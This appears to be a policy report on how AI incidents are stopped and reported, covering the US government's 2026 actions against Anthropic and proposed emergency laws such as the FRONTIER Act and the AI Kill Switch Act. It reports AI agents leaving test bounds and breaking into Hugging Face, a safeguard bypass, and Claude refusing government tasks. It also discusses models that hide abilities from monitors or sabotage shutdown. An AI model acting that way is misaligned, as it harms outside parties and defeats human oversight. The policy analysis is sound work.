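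Anthropic now stops some AI tasks automatically. Since August, monitoring software has checked for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm ends only one test run, so this trigger can be much more sensitive than one that shuts down a whole model.

### What outsiders can stop

Outsiders stopped two of these incidents before the AI companies knew about them. PyPI removed the malicious software, and Hugging Face ended the intrusion. But each was protecting its own systems and could not make the AI company stop its test.

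An outside evaluator can stop a test that it runs itself, but it cannot stop the company from using the model elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor every run continuously and to end any that goes out of bounds.

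METR and Redwood had no power to stop anything at OpenAI. Their three investigators worked at the company's offices over six days in total, according to a copy of their report posted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The review was useful, but it took place by invitation and weeks after the tests had ended.

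### Reporting deadlines

The law has so far been more specific about when companies must report an incident than about when they must stop one.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after the developer discovers it; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
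| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety incident as the act defines it | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | The state |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign its safety chapter | A serious incident involving the company's model | After the company becomes aware of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same authorities |

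California's definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or altering it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so it would qualify only as deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The false police tip almost certainly would not qualify.

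How a company classifies an incident can determine how quickly anyone hears about it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it within two days of the alert. It treated another, the wiki incident, more like a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about that incident for weeks before it became public. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The article points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which does set deadlines for reporting some of the same events.

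OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, sets out a voluntary reporting standard and includes six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The standard can reveal cases that fall below the legal thresholds, but OpenAI chose the thresholds for this standard too.

All of the fixed deadlines start only after the company learns of an incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a fixed deadline would not have started until then. The rules punish a company that finds an incident and doesn't report it, but the deadlines alone don't make companies look for incidents. They even discourage looking slightly, because a company that never detects an incident has nothing to report. SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk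 from using models internally.

Reporting an incident does not by itself stop the AI system involved. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports and must publish an anonymised summary each year, but the law does not let it order a company to switch off a model. A government needs a separate legal power to do that. Even with that power, it could not have used a report to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, seven days after the intrusion had ended. The EU code's five-day deadline would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 25 July.

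## What happened when the US government used emergency powers against an AI company?

A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. The letter apparently relied on export law, which normally governs what companies send abroad. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War had used procurement law to shut Anthropic out of defence work. Both measures took effect before Anthropic had a formal chance to respond.

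### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

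At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

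The alarm had begun when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They used this method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon method unlocked only routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked out of caution. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, many found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt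 new releases.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. On the night of the order, it described only minor, known vulnerabilities, and it mentioned the exploit code only in its later account. But several of the models it tested belong to other companies, so outsiders could check much of the comparison.

On 26 June, the government approved the use of Mythos 5 by a set of US organisations. The set comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

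### What Anthropic changed before the controls ended

While the models were off, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of the order's disruption to customers continued after the order ended.

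Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

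Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale would be based on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs and how easily other people could find the method. If an agreed scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could at least have argued about the same questions.

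The directive only halted a service, but the talks that ended it came with lasting promises about how Anthropic releases models. An agency imposing such terms on the whole industry would normally have to take public comments first. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether the government insisted on the promises. Bove reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much wider aim than repairing one safeguard. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to end the dispute quickly.

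### A letter with few limits

The government did not publish the directive or explain its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this act, the Commerce Department can privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity.

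The department has used these letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and published general restrictions about six weeks later. A private letter can serve as a stopgap while officials write a rule. The June order was far broader than earlier letters because it covered every foreign national in the world.

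Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This may explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff, some of whom could have helped repair the safeguards.

The letter was a very fast way to use emergency power, because the department did not have to publish a draft, hold a hearing or persuade another body that there was an emergency. Anthropic's accounts mention no expiry date. The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX also had no end date, but the aviation agency published it with its reasons, so airlines, pilots and foreign regulators could judge them.

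The legal trigger for the power is the hardest part to assess. Just Security says the power applies to activities that the department finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, but the reported concern in June was hacking. The department may have connected the two or relied on another provision, but outsiders cannot check its finding without seeing the letter.

Courts could have done little about a mistaken finding. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law that lets judges set aside arbitrary agency action. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington considered that argument from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had put on an export blacklist over alleged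 forced labour. The court found no extreme error and refused to suspend the listing. Anthropic would have had a better chance in court arguing that the order violated its constitutional rights than arguing that Fable 5 was safe.

### The case for the order

The government may have needed to keep its reason secret. If officials had announced it at once, attackers could have learned that a bypass existed and roughly where to look. Blockchain developers face the same problem when they queue a repair in public. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not share about hostile governments.

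Officials also had to decide early. Three days after the release, nobody could be sure how far the bypass reached, and the government could reverse a suspension more easily than Anthropic could undo a major cyberattack. Anthropic had itself presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Officials first let trusted American organisations back in, then lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, so they did not keep the power for its own sake.

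This is a reasonable defence of a short halt, but not of the way the government carried it out. A need to keep information from attackers does not justify withholding written details from Anthropic, which had to make the repair. On the day of the order, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government.

The order's scope also matched the danger poorly. Taken literally, it would have left American criminals with access to Fable 5 while cutting off British hospitals. It stopped both only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A narrower order might have dealt with hacking directly. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to the older Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the repair was ready, though it would have had to trust the system to recognise them.

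The improved safeguards are only partial evidence that the halt was necessary. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government obtained a stricter filter for a model that was already well protected.

Some observers suspected another motive. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security thinking. Just Security points out that the department could end such speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and what a company must do to address it.

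### What it cost customers

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people but did not estimate what they lost in either of its accounts. The damage was probably smaller than that number suggests, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still running. Withdrawing a model that companies had built into their products for a year would be much more disruptive.

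The order may also cause indirect harm. According to Kahn, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories and that investors would doubt whether American AI companies were safe investments. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, but it would have to collect more personal information from all its users in advance.

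### Shutting Claude out of defence work

The suspicion about motive came from a dispute that started months earlier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, required the department's AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

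On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

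The department then made formal designations under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers defence procurement. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is available to agencies across the government. An early analysis in Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

Under the 2018 act, an agency head who wants to exclude a supplier must normally notify it first and give it 30 days to respond. The agency head must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to reduce a supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency head may delay the notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), but must still give the supplier notice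 and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards.

Hegseth used the emergency powers. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received a notice dated 3 March on 4 March, but did not receive the written determination until 19 March, after the exclusion had taken effect.

The department had some reason to worry. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive military operation abroad. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the supporting memorandum, feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lawfare thought the designation had serious legal problems but accepted that Claude gave reason for concern about vendor reliability.

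The claim of urgency was weaker, because Hegseth had chosen the deadline himself. The department's order of 6 March told staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical but allowed up to 180 days, far longer than the 30 days normally allowed for a response. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. The department might reasonably have needed time to replace the model, but it could have used some of that time to hear the company first.

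### Two courts

Because the two laws send challenges to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under § 4713. It was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict and thought the risk to Anthropic was mainly financial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces that order, in which the judges called the meaning of "urgent" a novel and difficult question.

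On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had also dropped its main argument, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was running on national security systems. Just after the designation, the department was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and telling the company that they were "very close". Lin found no urgency that would excuse acting before a hearing.

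The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The judges disagreed mainly over what counts as a supply chain risk. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile saboteurs in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control, whatever the motive. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks could therefore qualify, even if Anthropic was open about it and meant well.

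Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and that under the majority's reading the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. If an honest disagreement over a contract can trigger an emergency exclusion, the government can use that power in ordinary negotiations.

The majority did not need to decide whether the department could skip the notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that any error was harmless because the department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to change its decision. The majority also rejected the constitutional complaint about the lack of a prior hearing, because the need to act quickly allowed the department to hold one afterwards.

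This reasoning makes the waiting period easy to avoid. An agency can claim urgency, exclude a supplier, and hear and reject its objections later, which legally makes up for the earlier omission. But the company has less bargaining power once it has lost its contracts, and the person considering its objections has already publicly decided against it. The court's approach would be safer if someone other than the secretary conducted the later hearing.

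The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

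### How the two measures compare

| | June export directive | Exclusion under § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Secretary of war |
| Trigger | Unpublished; reportedly a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Written finding of a supply chain risk, plus urgency to skip the notice |
| Scope | Two models and all foreign nationals; in practice, every user | Claude in the department's systems and in contractors' work for it |
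| Duration | No known end date; lasted 18 days | No end date; still in force in November |
| Review | None under ordinary administrative law; other claims very narrow | Reconsideration by the secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |

The law limited the June directive much less than the exclusion, yet the directive ended far sooner. This was because Anthropic was willing to build the better safeguard the government wanted in June, but would not accept the contract term it wanted in February. Each measure therefore lasted as long as the officials behind it remained dissatisfied. The 2018 act requires agencies to review their exclusions every year, but the agency that imposed an exclusion is the one that reviews it.

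A short expiry would have improved the June directive without slowing it down. If the directive had lapsed after 14 days unless renewed, the Commerce Department would have had to restate its case on 26 June, the day the government approved limited use of Mythos 5. The department could have done so without revealing the bypass publicly, since American judges often read classified evidence in private.

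## What emergency powers over AI do laws and bills provide?

Congress had never written a law for switching off an AI model, so the Commerce Department apparently used export law when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein soon argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it or by what standard. In July, House members introduced two bills that would supply such a framework. The bills take almost opposite approaches to courts and expiry dates.

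### What the commerce secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

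In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

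The trigger is less strict than these figures make it look, because a catastrophic risk can be "imminent" even if the harm is not near. An imminent catastrophic risk is defined as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a model that might help someone build a weapon in three years' time already presents such a risk. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but a company would have to wait some time for a ruling.

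The secretary could limit an order to one group of users, one kind of use or one way of accessing the model, and could let use continue where specified safeguards are in place. The secretary would not have to start with the narrowest order that would work, but would have to lift any part no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

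The power covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue. The early-warning system covers far fewer developers, only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would then have to consider an order but could decide against one.

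### Provisional and final orders

The secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" before completing the full finding. Normally the developer first gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The secretary can postpone these steps by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait for them.

A provisional order takes effect when the company receives it. It must describe the dangerous conduct with reasonable precision, give the preliminary reasons and state what would end the restriction. In June, Anthropic received none of this information in writing. The secretary must also send a copy of the order within three days to four congressional committees, which can ask questions but cannot end the order.

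A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order without anyone else's vote, for up to 90 days at a time and as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Presidents have extended national emergencies for decades under a similar arrangement, though a developer could challenge each renewal of a final order in court.

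A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill also contains waiting periods, mostly for the government. The Commerce Department would have to take public comments on its regulations, and any increase in the size threshold for covered developers could not take effect for 180 days. A company could change its own safety framework immediately and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, as under California's SB 53. The bill would displace much of that law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws the bill targets.

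### Forty-five days without a judge

The clock starts when the company receives a provisional order. If the company applies for a hearing on the last permitted day and the secretary uses all the available time, it runs like this:

- **Day 3:** The congressional committees have a copy of the order.
- **Day 10:** The company applies for a hearing.
- **Day 40:** The secretary decides, after a hearing that an officer of the secretary's choosing may conduct.
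- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. If so, the company can now ask a court to review it.
- **Day 55:** If the company sued on day 45, the court must have set a timetable. It has no deadline for ruling.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it.

A company can speed this up by applying sooner. If it applied on day 1, the decision would be due by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it. The bill also discourages the secretary from delaying. Once a company has applied for a hearing, the secretary cannot issue a final order without deciding the application, so if the secretary never decides, the restriction ends on day 45.

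At the hearing, the secretary must give the company all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules, which use it for temporary suspensions of suppliers, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. The department that issued the order would also judge whether the evidence was adequate.

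Until the secretary issues a final order, no court may review, suspend or limit the provisional one. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company could use this exception to argue that Congress had given the secretary too much power. The exception does not clearly cover a claim that the secretary had used a valid power to punish a company for its opinions, which is close to the argument Anthropic won with against the Department of War in California. The Supreme Court wants clear wording before it reads a law as barring courts from hearing constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but the company would first have to spend time arguing that the judge could.

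The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. If section 8 had been in force and Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, the decision would not have been due until 13 July, almost two weeks after the controls ended. Anthropic could also have applied that day for the order to be lifted, and the secretary would have had to answer in writing within 14 days, by 27 June. Either way, nobody outside the Commerce Department would have had to rule on the order while it was in force.

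No court could have ruled on the provisional order afterwards either, at least on ordinary legal grounds. Going to court requires a final order, which the secretary can issue only while a provisional one is in effect. If the secretary lifts the provisional order or lets it expire without issuing a final one, that requirement is never met. A secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days on weak evidence and never have to defend the decision before a judge. The summary from Trahan's office mentions judicial review in Washington but leaves out the bar on reviewing provisional orders.

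The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. A provisional order that expires without further action would therefore become public only if the company or someone in Congress revealed it. Section 8 does not forbid the company from doing so, and Anthropic announced the June directive on the day it arrived.

The bill forbids the secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same or similar conduct unless the facts are materially different. But the bill also bars courts from reviewing provisional orders, including the second one, so the company could not get a court to check whether the facts had changed. The company might instead sue under another clause, which makes restrictions that do not follow section 8 unenforceable and lets developers challenge them in court. A judge would then have to reconcile that clause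 with the ban on review. If the judge applied the ban, two consecutive orders could keep a model offline for 90 days without judicial review.

The sponsors had some reason to keep judges out at first. In a real emergency, a judge who suspended an order after a hurried hearing might let the catastrophe happen. Forty-five days is also much shorter than the year that small businesses waited for the Supreme Court to strike down Trump's tariffs. These are reasons to let an order stay in force while a court considers it, but not to bar courts from ever considering an order that has lapsed, since a ruling at that stage could not endanger anyone.

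### Binding the president as well

If the FRONTIER Act passed, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would keep an administration from switching to a looser law when section 8 became inconvenient, as Trump switched to another trade law the day he lost the tariff case.

The rule applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. The Department of War excluded Anthropic over contract terms and fears about its reliability, so section 8 probably would not have prevented the exclusion. The June directive is harder to classify because the government never published its reason. An official could avoid section 8 by citing foreign access to sensitive technology instead of catastrophe, and a company would then have to prove that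 this was not the real reason.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring less drastic options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving operations to an earlier version.

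The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these tools after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Any of four events outside testing would count:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
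- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Under this trigger, the department can issue an order only after an incident has happened, even if a company's own tests suggested that its model was about to cause a disaster. The trigger is also very broad, because the last event on the list requires no harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. As drafted, the power could also cover an AI agent that takes an unwanted shortcut while organizing someone's files, though a shutdown would be disproportionate in that case.

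The bill's exclusion of testing is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the attack was not a covered incident. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. A company and a department should not have to settle that question during an attack. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids the question by covering internal use and making no exception for tests.

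The AI Kill Switch Act also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes this as revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. On that reading, a model released this year would not count, because it earned nothing last year. The department could correct this in its required annual update of the definitions.

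A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit at any time in the first 60 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could have filed its case in June on the night the letter arrived. But an order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the department to lift it once the danger has passed. The department must report each order to Congress but has no deadline. Defying an order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

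A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act expires automatically, but a company cannot challenge it in court. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court immediately, but an order could last for years if nobody overturns it.

### Three days to find a judge

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials in named offices halt the development or use of a model, order specific repairs, or recall a model already in service. Such an order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

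On this timetable, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by the evening of Monday 15 June and present its evidence to a judge, or let the controls on Anthropic's models end. Because the government has to start the case, a small company without lawyers ready to sue would get the same protection as a large one.

Three days is a short time to work out what a new model can do, so officials might ask for an extension in every case, and judges have often deferred to the government in the first days of a crisis. ARI also doesn't say how long an order could last while the court deliberates, and that period may matter more than the 72-hour limit.

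Another part of ARI's blueprint could restrict AI companies more often than the emergency power. ARI wants each company's safety framework to include conditions for stopping. For example, a company would halt further development or deployment whenever there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The 72-hour limit does not apply to such a halt. If a regulator could start the dispute, it could stop a model without declaring an emergency.

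### Europe, China and older American laws

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. These measures are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

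Article 93 sets out a slower process than the American bills do. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. Before it can require measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A withdrawal has no fixed end date, so it suits a model that breaks the law better than one with a fault that could be fixed in a week.

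China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers that find illegal content to quickly stop generating it, remove it and retrain the model. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. This is an ordinary penalty, not an emergency power. China's Cybersecurity Law does let the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in an area during a major public security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Such a restriction would affect everyone in the area, whether or not they were using AI, and a model running elsewhere would keep working.

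The United States has other laws that an administration might try to adapt. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, helps the government obtain goods and services, so it is poorly suited to stopping them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but it would not easily cover an American company serving American customers. Export law proved more useful in June.

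| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (bill) | Preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Up to 45 days | Hearing within the department; no ordinary court review before a final order |
| FRONTIER Act, final order (bill) | Written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | 90 days, renewable on new findings | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
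| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security | No limit | Reconsideration by the department; D.C. Circuit |
| ARI's blueprint (proposal) | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials in named offices | 72 hours unless the government goes to court | A court decides whether to extend the order |
| EU AI Act, article 93 (in force) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No fixed limit | EU courts |
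| China's 2023 generative AI rules (in force) | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Regulators | No fixed limit | Administrative appeal or lawsuit |
| US export law (in force) | The department finds that an activity needs a licence | Commerce Department | No fixed limit | Very narrow |

In every row, the executive makes the initial decision. Only ARI would require the government to get someone else's agreement to continue.

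### Thirty days before release

A government might need its emergency powers less often if it examined models before their release. Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. The order requires agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. During this waiting period, only the government can examine the model.

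The 30-day length was a compromise between a May draft that allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials who wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the general public could wait longer. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that a White House spokeswoman defended the order as a common-sense balance between innovation and security.

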